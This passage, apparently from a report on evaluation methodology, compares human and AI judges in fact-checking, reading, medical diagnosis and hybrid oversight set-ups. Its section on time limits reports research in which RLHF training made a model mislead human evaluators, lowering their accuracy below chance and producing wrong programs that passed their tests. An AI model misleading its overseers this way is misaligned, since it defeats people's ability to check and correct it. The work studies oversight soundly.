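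The first panel's score is uncertain because the paper's main text gives 80.6%, while an appendix gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same panel, with no explanation for the difference. If the higher figure is right, the model's lead over that panel was 3 points instead of 7, and practice raised the panels' scores by only about one point.

How ties were scored could account for a difference of this size. Jain and colleagues counted an evenly split panel's verdict as "inaccurate". If errors were independent, four raters who are each right 75% of the time would tie on about one sentence in five, and six such raters on about one in eight. With panels of mixed sizes, perhaps 8% of all sentences would end in a tie. If four fifths of the sentences were accurate, counting every tie as "accurate" instead would raise the panel's score by about five points. This is only a guess at the cause, but it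 shows how much the rule for ties can affect a score when an experimenter pools an even number of votes.

Individuals were 7.6 points more accurate in the later wave than in the first, a larger gain than voting produced in the first wave. The later raters came from the same pool and had worked on earlier rounds of the experiment or on similar tasks for other teams. They also seem to have taken more time. People completed 25.2 ratings an hour in the first wave and 13.0 in the later one. The later figure is an average over four experiments, and in three of them people also had to read a model's assistance, so it overstates how much unassisted people slowed down. The better raters may also have been more likely to come back. The 7.6 points could reflect experience, extra time, a change in who took part, or all of these.

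The model's 1.9-point lead over the practised panel amounts to about 36 sentences. If the model and the panel made mistakes independently, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.1 points, and the lead would fall just short of significance at the 5% level. If they shared many mistakes, as is likely when some sentences are hard for everyone, the standard error would be smaller and the evidence for the lead stronger. The practised panel was smaller than the first, and a larger one might have closed some of the gap.

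### Answers that counted as wrong

People could choose "can't confidently assess", which Jain and colleagues scored as wrong. The model could have labelled a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", but it always answered "accurate" or "inaccurate", so it never lost points for not giving a verdict.

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) shows how much the treatment of missing verdicts can affect a comparison between models. Yao, Sun and Xue asked several models whether news stories written by GPT-4o were accurate, and the models sometimes gave no verdict. All 47 stories contained errors. GPT-4o was right about 36, wrong about 9 and gave no verdict on 2. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, was right about 29, wrong about 8 and gave no verdict on 10. GPT-4o leads by 77% to 62% if missing verdicts count as mistakes, but only by 80% to 78% if they are excluded.

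Neither way of scoring is right for every purpose. A developer who needs a label for every sentence has to treat a missing verdict as a failure, or replace it with a guess. A developer who can send doubtful sentences to someone else should want judges to admit uncertainty, and scoring it as an error penalises them for doing so. (Models can lose the habit easily. When Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 search results for individual claims, it declined to answer less often and gave more correct verdicts, but it also gave more incorrect ones. It tended to guess even when the search had found nothing.)

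In the DeepMind experiment, forcing people to guess would have added at least half a point for every 1% of ratings marked "can't confidently assess", assuming the guesses were no worse than coin flips. Even if 4% of individual ratings were marked this way, better-than-chance guesses would have added only two to four points. That would not have closed the 12.6-point gap, but it could have nearly closed the 5-point gap with practised individuals. The effect on panels would have been smaller because other members usually outvote a person who declines to answer.

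The researchers also counted "unsupported" verdicts, "disputed" verdicts and tied panels as "inaccurate". These rules made human verdicts more likely to flag a sentence, which reduces their accuracy if most of the sentences are accurate. The paper doesn't give the share of inaccurate sentences or separate hit and false-alarm rates, so readers cannot tell how much of the model's lead comes from being better at telling accurate sentences from inaccurate ones, or what a rule that approved every sentence would have scored. If 80% of the sentences were accurate, that rule would have scored higher than the average individual in the first wave.

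### Would better pay have helped?

Jain and colleagues ran a test relevant to Marcus's remark about underpaid crowd workers. They offered a group of raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. The overall accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

These scores are lower than those in the table because they cover only the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. The model was right on 60.5% of them, so people were already more accurate than the model. The bonus seemed to help most on the sentences the model got wrong, where people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters with a bonus may have checked difficult sentences more carefully. But the result only just reached significance (p = 0.049), it was one of many comparisons, and it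 is based on about 110 sentences.

The bonus may also have been too hard to win. A person who is right 70% of the time and rates 36 sentences, the average in that wave, has about a one-in-nine chance of scoring 80% or more. Someone who noticed that the task was hard had little reason to work for the bonus. The test gives no evidence that money closes the gap with the model, but it did not cover higher hourly pay, a bonus that more raters could win, or the easier sentences that made up most of the full test.

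The DeepMind results are firmer evidence than SAFE's, but they don't show that models generally check facts better than people. The model led in all four comparisons, though practice and voting together cut its lead from 12.6 points to 1.9. The human raters were all Prolific participants, and the model was from 2024. Current models are much stronger and would probably lead by more against the same raters.

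### Professional fact-checkers and specialists

Professional fact-checkers would be a better human comparison. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied people on the social network X who ask one of two chatbots, Grok or Perplexity, whether a post is true. For 100 of these posts, they compared the chatbots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so the chatbots' rates were six to ten percentage points lower than the human rate.

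The comparison also depended on the version of the model. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and at a rate not significantly different from the human rate. With only 100 posts, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points.

Without the 64% figure, readers could not have interpreted the other two. A much larger study lacks an equivalent figure. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 15 models with those of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, on more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact uses six grades, from "true" down to "pants on fire". The researchers measured performance with macro F1, which combines how often a model is right when it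 gives a grade with what share of the claims of that grade it finds, then averages over the grades. A perfect score is 1. Standard models without search scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning added little, and web search helped moderately.

No second fact-checker graded the same claims, so nobody knows what a competent human would score. A model that answers "mostly true" where PolitiFact has "true" gets no credit, even though two professionals could easily differ by one grade. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy on a simplified true/false scale. With all six grades, it graded between 10% and 47% of the claims correctly, depending on the grade.

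Scores rose to as much as 0.90 when DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could do well by finding the right summary and copying the answer. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence of retrieval than of judgment.

Experienced fact-checkers can disagree even when the only options are true and false. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experts label about 300 claims from AI systems' answers about the news this way. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about how strict to be. One claim was that "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council, and experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported "most". Senior experts settled the disputed cases, and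 the results became the reference labels.

An AI judge with web access then checked the same claims. The published averages imply that it flagged about 77% of the false claims and 27% of the true ones, and agreed with the labels 74% of the time. The researchers had made about 20% of the claims false, so a rule that approved everything would have scored about 80%. (*VeriFact*, a system for checking machine-written summaries of patients' records, has a similar problem in the other direction. *VeriFact* (2025) reports 92.7% agreement with clinicians on whole sentences, but the records supported a large majority of them, so approving everything would also have looked good.)

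A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of the AI judge's false alarms in the news test, where the AI had flagged a claim and the experts had passed it, and found that 60% of the flags were correct or at least defensible. For example, the AI flagged a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The experts had instructions to answer "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted a claim, so the AI judge was partly applying a stricter standard. Wilde and colleagues did not also review the claims that the experts had rejected and the AI had passed, so their review can't show which side was more accurate.

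The 27% false-alarm rate also cannot apply to ordinary use. When Wilde and colleagues ran their judge on thousands of answers from four leading models, it flagged an average of 0.85% to 4.3% of the claims in an answer, depending on the model. Even if every flag had been wrong, the false-alarm rate would have been below 5%. The claims in the test that produced the 27% rate must have been much more contentious than typical ones.

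In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI system that wrote 1,614 notes over three months, and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher out of 100. But 13% of the AI's notes scored high enough overall for X to show them publicly, compared with 18% of the human notes.

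Timing explains at least part of that contradiction. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so people usually wrote first. The typical AI note received 22 ratings and the typical human note 51, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. These scores measure helpfulness rather than accuracy, though, and X labelled the AI's notes as AI-written, which could have swayed raters either way.

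Specialists should be harder for a model to outperform than volunteers. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field and asked them to check AI-written research reports on questions the students had posed. On the 143 claims with known answers, the students were right 60.8% of the time, and an AI agent built on GPT-4.1 was right about 73% of the time.

The researchers had inserted errors into 120 of the 143 claims, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, far better than the specialists or the agent. This favored judges who rejected claims readily. The specialists had reason to be less suspicious, because only about 27% of the other claims in the reports were unsupported. The agent's 12-point lead could therefore come from rejecting claims more readily, from being better at distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones, or from both.

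Even so, the specialists missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors. They gave 87 correct verdicts in total, so they missed 33 errors if they wrongly rejected all 23 sound claims, and 56 if they accepted all of them. They were working in their own fields, on reports they had chosen as the ones they felt most confident about, and they had to pass the hidden test to receive full pay.

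## Experiments on time, tools and the number of attempts

People tire over a session and remember the cases they have already judged, whereas a model can start every case fresh and judge the same case fifty times in parallel. An experimenter therefore cannot give a person and a model identical conditions, and has to decide which ones to keep equal.

### Four rules for a fair budget

| What the experimenter holds equal | Question the comparison answers | Main difficulty |
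|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Which judge is better when a verdict is due by a deadline? | Fifty model samples run in parallel take little longer than one |
| Cost | Which judge gives better verdicts for the same money? | Wages and model prices change, so the result needs a date |
| Information and tools | Which judge makes better use of the same evidence? | A model has absorbed far more text than any person before the test starts |
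| Nothing, and each judge works at its best | How good can people, or models, be at this task? | Somebody has to find the best set-up for each side, and it may be unaffordable |

Suppose a judge has three minutes to stop an AI agent from making a payment, and the record of what the agent did is 4,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, a person can read less than a fifth of it. A test to choose this judge should give people and models equal clock time, and the person will probably lose to the model. With a day to study the same record, the person might win, and that result is the one that matters to a developer investigating the payment afterwards.

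It is hard to give people and models the same number of attempts, whatever the rule. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, let each person see a question only once, because people might judge it better the second time. The nearest human equivalent of sampling a model fifty times is asking fifty people, which costs fifty times as much as asking one. Whether the attempts come from people or a model, they must be reduced to a single verdict. If an experimenter counted a model as right whenever *any* of its fifty attempts was right, a model that guessed at random would score almost 100% on yes/no questions.

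Instructions affect how much of their allotted time people use. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes two kinds of human baseline. On one set of tasks, people had to reach a given score. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, they were told to score as high as they could in eight hours. People who are allowed to stop at "good enough" have less time in practice than the official limit. The RE-Bench participants could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores, so the human baseline was partly a hybrid one.

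### Forty-five seconds or an hour

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) had people answer the same questions with and without a time limit. Its texts, which supplied the stories for the 2024 debate experiment, average about 4,000 words, and each question has four possible answers. Five crowd workers per question had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five seconds to choose. Three to five others read the whole text, with no time limit, and answered 20 questions about it. Almost exactly half of the questions count as hard, meaning that most of the timed workers got them wrong.

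The timed workers earned a bonus of 20 cents per right answer and averaged $1.03 for ten questions, so they got about 51% right. In a later check, the majority vote of three new readers with no time limit was right 93.5% of the time. The best model that Pang and colleagues tested scored 55.4%.

A paper in 2021 could have reported that a model had surpassed people at reading if it used the timed workers as the human baseline, but people led by 38 points when the baseline was unhurried readers. The two human scores are not strictly comparable, because one is an individual average and the other a panel vote, and because the timed workers also answered questions that the researchers later discarded. Neither difference is likely to explain the 42-point gap between the scores.

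The unhurried readers also had more information than the model. Most models at the time could process only a few hundred words at once, so the best system used a separate program to select extracts from the story, much as the timed workers searched for keywords. GPT-4-Turbo, which could process a whole story, later scored 92.5% on the two-choice version used in the debate experiment.

The timed workers' failures define the hard half, so their score on it is bound to be low. Some questions are there because those five people happened to guess badly, so five new workers with the same 45 seconds would do somewhat better. Measuring the effect of a time limit on the hard questions requires people who did not help select those questions.

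Extra time and a search engine do not always make up for missing knowledge. Specialists wrote GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got only 34% right. Guessing would give 25%, and people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%. Search would presumably help more on ordinary questions.

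GPQA's best-known subset, Diamond, has the same selection problem as QuALITY's hard half. It keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This guarantees that those non-experts score poorly on Diamond and the two experts score perfectly, so neither score is a fair baseline for a model.

### Three minutes per answer

Wen and colleagues gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a QuALITY question was right. The readers had the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. They judged correctly 57% to 59% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. In the debate experiment, people who saw neither the passage nor any arguments scored 60%.

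The researchers then trained the model with RLHF, using an automatic stand-in for human approval. The model became no better at the questions, but the readers' accuracy fell to 52% in one version and 41.5% in the other, which is worse than flipping a coin. Ten students judging programs, with ten minutes each and the option of running their own tests, went from 69% to 54%. On programs that were wrong both before and after training, their hit rate fell from 70% to 52%. (Wen and colleagues report these mistakes as false positives, meaning approvals of wrong programs. For a judge whose job is to flag wrong programs, they are misses.)

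Time was evidently short, since the readers used their full three minutes and the students averaged at least nine of their ten minutes. But Wen and colleagues never varied the limits, so their results don't show how many of the mistakes came from hurry. The people in the debate experiment who scored higher had more time, but they also had weeks of practice and quotations that a program had verified.

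Minutes per question can also be a misleading measure of the time budget. Pang and colleagues' unhurried readers spent 50 to 60 minutes on 20 questions, or at most three minutes each, the same as Wen and colleagues' readers. Pang and colleagues' readers could do well at that pace because they read the text once for all 20 questions. Someone who gets a new 4,000-word passage with each question needs about 16 minutes just to read it.

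Pay affected what the students reported. A verdict given with full confidence earned them $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong, while admitting that they were unsure earned them $2. A student who was guessing would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability.

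### Doctors with and without reference books

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a rule about tools can matter. Its judges assess patients rather than AI outputs, but comparing them raises the same problems. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. A physician or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the answers and test results. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors with different roles.

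The researchers barred the 21 physicians in the 2025 version, 17 of them in primary care, from using search engines, language models or other outside resources because the original cases are online. They set no time limit but asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible. The physicians averaged 11.8 minutes per case and 36 cases each, about seven hours of work, and made the right diagnosis 19.9% of the time.

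Microsoft published new results in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives physicians' scores with and without textbooks and online references.

| Judge | Year | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 2025 | 19.9% |
| Physicians without references | 2026 | 22% |
| Physicians with textbooks and online references | 2026 | 36% |
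| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 2025 | 78.6% |
| MAI-DxO with o3, one panel | 2025 | 81.9% |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 2025 | 85.5% |
| MAI-DxO | 2026 | 83% |

In 2026, physicians with references scored 36%, about 14 points higher than those without references and 16 points higher than physicians in the 2025 study. The two-point difference between those gaps reflects everything else that changed between the studies, and could easily be chance. If the two groups of 2026 physicians were otherwise alike, references cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47.

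News reports compared the AI with different groups of physicians. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which fits the 36% figure. 박's Korean report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), led with "3.7 times", which uses the 22% figure.

The 36% is hard to interpret. A physician with web access might find the published case or, as Nori and colleagues worried, see an AI-written summary in the search results. Either would raise the score without improving the physician's own judgment. The AI may also have seen some cases in training. The 2025 study guarded against this with a test set of the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. That protection is weaker for newer models such as GPT-5.5, which was among the best performers in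 2026 according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026).

Extra attempts explain little of the AI's lead. Running several panels and combining their diagnoses added 3.6 points in 2025, while o3 without any panel was already almost 59 points ahead of the physicians. The extra panels also ordered more tests, which raised the average bill from $4,735 to $7,184 per case. That increase works out to about $68,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Running the model cost only about 15 cents per case.

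The AI also led when its spending on tests was no higher than the physicians'. The physicians' questions and tests cost $2,963 per case. An older model, GPT-4o, scored 49.3% at $2,745, and a budget version of MAI-DxO scored 79.9% at $2,396.

Nobody has compared both sides at their best on these cases. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals would usually pass such patients to specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues ask whether an individual doctor or a hospital team is the right comparison. The best of their 21 physicians scored 41%, although some of that was luck. Even if all 21 had been equally good, the highest score over 36 cases would have been about 33%. The results support the claim that the AI beats lone generalists on rare, difficult cases, which is much weaker than what the title of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) suggests. EconoTimes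 reports that on more typical emergency cases the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%, a smaller but still large lead.

### Tired people and truncated texts

Seven hours of difficult diagnoses would tire most physicians. Nori and colleagues shuffled the cases for each physician so that no case always came last, but the average accuracy still includes any effect of tiredness. If accuracy fell steadily from 24% at the start to 16% at the end, the average would be 20%, and a reader would not know that rested physicians do better. Experimenters can look for such a decline by comparing early and late verdicts. Comparing hit rates and false-alarm rates separately also helps, because a tired judge may have changed only their threshold, like the factory inspectors mentioned earlier.

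Crowd workers may also click through a task without reading. To check for effort, Pang and colleagues put one question of their own into every ten that the timed workers answered. They also removed any untimed reader whose accuracy fell below 75% in a round. Without any filter, a comparison partly measures how many people were not paying attention. Filters raise the human score, but they are reasonable if a developer would also apply them in practice. An accuracy filter works only where somebody has trustworthy answers.

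Long transcripts are difficult for both human and model judges. A person needs more than three hours to read a 50,000-word transcript of an AI agent's work, and is likely to skim. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software that supplies the transcript has to cut or summarise anything longer. If the software cut the part containing the bad action, the model will probably pass the transcript, and the experimenter will record a miss that no skill could have prevented. Even when the whole text fits, a model may use some parts of it less reliably than others. Experimenters can check for this by planting the same error near the beginning, middle and end of different transcripts and comparing the hit rates.

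### The price of a right answer

Pang and colleagues' payments show what accuracy cost in 2021. A timed worker earned $2.25 plus an average bonus of $1.03 for ten questions, or 33 cents per question. An untimed reader earned $6.50 plus a bonus of $8.13 for 20 questions, or 73 cents per question. The untimed readers' bonus was at most 50 cents per question and required agreement with the majority, so they must have agreed with it at least 81% of the time. The table uses 81% as their accuracy.

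| Judge, at 2021 pay | Cost per question | Right answers | Cost of each additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One timed worker | $0.33 | 51% | |
| One untimed reader | $0.73 | 81% | $1.35 |
| Majority of three untimed readers | $2.19 | 93.5% | $12 |

The last column is more useful than the number of right answers per dollar. It shows that an untimed reader is worth using instead of a timed worker if a wrong answer does more than $1.35 of damage, and that three untimed readers are worth using instead of one if a wrong answer does more than $12. The timed worker gives the most right answers per dollar, about 1.6, compared with 1.1 for the untimed reader and 0.4 for the panel, but a random guesser who works for free and is right a quarter of the time would beat all three on that measure.

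These prices are approximate. The untimed readers' own votes helped to decide the majority, which makes them look better than they were, and their pay also covered rating the quality of each question. The panel saw only questions that had passed a check for ambiguity, so voting probably added less than the table implies, and the true price of its extra right answers is probably above $12.

The same calculation can include a model's price. Reading one of these texts costs about 1.5 cents at an illustrative $3 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), not counting the cost of writing an answer. The 73 cents paid for one untimed reader would buy about 47 model readings. Giving the model 47 attempts and the person one is therefore a fair way to decide how to spend 73 cents, but a poor way to test which judge reads better.

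### When the hurried person is the right comparison

Slow, careful judging may not be available to developers in practice. Wen and colleagues describe verdicts from experts with no time limit as too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. They add that companies often rely on feedback from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each judgment. The three minutes allowed in their own experiments was longer than that.

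For routine decisions, the objection is right. A company with a million answers to label would need 50,000 hours of work even at three minutes each. If it can't pay for more than that, it should compare the model with people who have three minutes per answer, because how well they would do with an hour is irrelevant to its choice.

The same reasoning applies to the model. If the company will run it once per answer, the test should use one run, because a majority vote over fifty runs would overstate its performance. The test should also give the model the same search tools and length limits it will have in deployment. Comparing a human under realistic conditions with a model under idealised ones answers neither the practical question nor the question about capability.

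Slow judging is also practical more often than the objection implies, because some decisions involve few cases. Anthropic could not have had people read hundreds of millions of transcripts, but a team of specialists could spend days on each of the four incidents it found. A company can have experts take their time studying a few hundred of its million answers, and it needs their verdicts as reference labels anyway.

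Training a model can make the practical comparison out of date. Wen and colleagues' students misjudged more programs after training had rewarded the model for programs that passed two simple tests, a stand-in for the students' approval. Some of the wrong programs then passed every test the students wrote. A developer who had chosen hurried people because of their earlier error rate would have needed to test them again on the new model's programs.

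## Experiments with hybrid judges

A hybrid judge can be more accurate than people working alone but less accurate than the model working alone, in which case it wastes people's time. Whether an experiment counts as a success for the hybrid therefore depends on the baseline the experimenter chose.

### What a hybrid has to beat

An experimenter can compare a hybrid with people alone, with the model alone, or with whichever of the two scores higher. Where a law or a company's policy requires a person to decide, the comparison with people alone is the one that matters, because it shows whether the model helps them. Someone who is free to choose any judge needs the comparison with the better of the two, because a hybrid that scores lower makes more mistakes than one of them does alone.

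*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people followed the same procedure on different tasks. They saw a case and the AI's prediction, then made the final decision.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

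On hotel reviews, the hybrid was 14 points more accurate than people alone but four points less accurate than the AI alone, so a paper could truthfully report either a gain or a loss. On the bird images, the hybrid outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, a result called complementarity.

Another baseline is deference, the score of someone who accepts every answer the model gives. This equals the model's own accuracy when the model gives its best answer, as in open consultancy, where the model chooses which side to argue. To beat deference there, a judge has to catch the model's mistakes without rejecting too many of its right answers.

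Comparing a hybrid with whichever of the person or the model scored higher is slightly unfair to the hybrid. If the person and the model are equally good and each score has a standard error of two points, the higher score will overstate their true accuracy by about 1.1 points on average, while the hybrid's score has no such bias. An experimenter can avoid this by using one set of cases to decide which of the two is better and another to compare it with the hybrid.

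### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine them, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure known as Hedges' *g*. A positive value means the hybrid did better.

| Hybrid compared with | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
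| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they make something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Judging whether an output is acceptable is a decision task, so −0.27 is the more relevant figure. The last row is more discouraging for hybrid judges, because models now outscore typical raters on many judging tasks.

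Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at telling when to trust it. That would explain the bird and hotel-review results, but they did not test it. Results varied very widely between experiments, and people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. The average is therefore decent evidence about people who take a model's advice, but weak evidence about routing, in which the model decides some cases by itself.

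The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since automated the work in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, this time only from experiments with generative AI. The results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Hybrids again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18). That interval includes the earlier estimate of −0.23, so there is no clear sign that hybrids have got worse.

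Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. In the other 91%, a reader cannot tell whether the hybrid did better than the AI would have done alone. Hybrids did better where people and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that such experiments may have differed in other ways. The agents may have misread some papers, and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

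### Conversations with an unreliable model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a well-known success for hybrids. It tested sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task where a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help. They stand in for people who will one day have to supervise models that know more than any expert.

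The Anthropic team used multiple-choice questions with four options. Some came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from history to law. Others came from QuALITY, and people had five minutes for each of these, too little time to read the story it was about. They could question a chat model in any way they liked.

| Judge | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 57.2% | 48.6% |
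| Model, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |

Assisted individuals beat the best version of the model by about ten points on both tasks. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it, so the assisted scores have a standard error of between two and four points, and the lead is probably not due to chance.

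Bowman and colleagues started with five people on each of two tasks, MMLU and QuALITY, and removed the best performer from each group. Working alone, one of these two people scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, more than the assisted panels did. Removing them makes sense for sandwiching, which needs people who lack the relevant knowledge or skill, but a developer who could hire them would not have needed the hybrid. The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question. Real supervisors would not have those answers, though accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work.

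### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and proposed a less flattering explanation for part of the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Someone can beat both baselines this way without ever noticing a mistake by the model.

A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose a person knows the answers to some MMLU questions and guesses the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right. To score 57.2%, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they now copy the model on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, their score is

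0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%.

The assisted people scored 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, because the model was probably worse than usual on the questions people did not know, and people are sometimes sure of a wrong answer. Still, the entire 18-point gain could have occurred without any critical checking.

Recchia and colleagues' own evidence comes from the length of the conversations. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the model, one might expect the opposite. But people presumably ask more about hard questions, and they get more of those wrong however much they ask, so cross-examination could still explain their success.

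Voting raised the score of unassisted people on MMLU by 8.8 points, but that of assisted people by only 2.6, as would happen if they had all picked up the same mistakes from the model. On QuALITY, voting added 9.2 points for assisted people. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY, and hardly anyone could have known the answers beforehand. The calculation above gives 72% for QuALITY, about five points below the actual score. People reported asking the model for quotations and then searching the story for them, and this checking may account for the difference.

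The explanation matters because the benefit of "answer if you know" shrinks as models improve. The extended 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* makes the same point about human knowledge that models lack. If a model is right 95% of the time, a person who is also right on 95% of the questions they feel sure about would add nothing by answering them. A person who can find flaws in the model's argument might still be useful.

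### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would rarely help. They recruited 106 British freelancers and gave each of them 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

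GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The people with the list were right on 73% and those without it on 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After roughly 16 hours of research each, the participants did no better than someone who had immediately accepted every answer from GPT-4.

Beating deference is harder than it sounds, because most of the answers a person might overrule are correct. On questions with two options, overruling the model helps only if

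(share of wrong answers overruled) × (1 − *a*) > (share of right answers overruled) × *a*,

where *a* is the model's accuracy. GPT-4 gave 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so a participant had to overrule wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. Someone who overruled 25% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones would have scored just under 74%, despite having some ability to tell them apart. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19. This is the problem of rare bad answers again, and it gets worse as the model gets better.

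The participants had some of that ability, because their confidence moved less towards the model's answer when the answer was wrong. But on average they were still more confident in the model's wrong answers after doing the research than before. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and had taken this as support. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The list of questions was a poor remedy, since experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

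An earlier experiment by the same researchers had a similar result. People who chatted with GPT-3.5 about such questions were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Others who also read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

The participants were laypeople working on specialist questions, so experts might well have done better than deference. Still, the results are a good reason to include deference as a baseline. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than open consultancy with a leading model.

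### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Routing avoids some of this trouble because people never see the cases the model decides, so they cannot change its right answers to wrong ones. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues measured the model's confidence as the share of its samples that agreed with the majority. They kept the model's verdict where that share was above 0.62 and used the human panel's verdict on the rest.

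Routing can raise accuracy only through the cases that people receive:

gain = share of cases routed × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

The rule sent people 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%. On those, the panel was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%, so the gain was

0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points,

which lifted the total from 87.7% to 89.3%. In other words, the panel got about 30 more sentences right than the model would have. Even a perfect panel would have raised the total only to about 93.5%, because the model made most of its mistakes on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold.

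The amount of human work was modest. At the first wave's average pace, collecting five or six ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take about 60 hours, or two hours for each additional correct verdict. Having people rate every sentence would take about 420 hours, and the result would be worse if their ratings replaced the model's.

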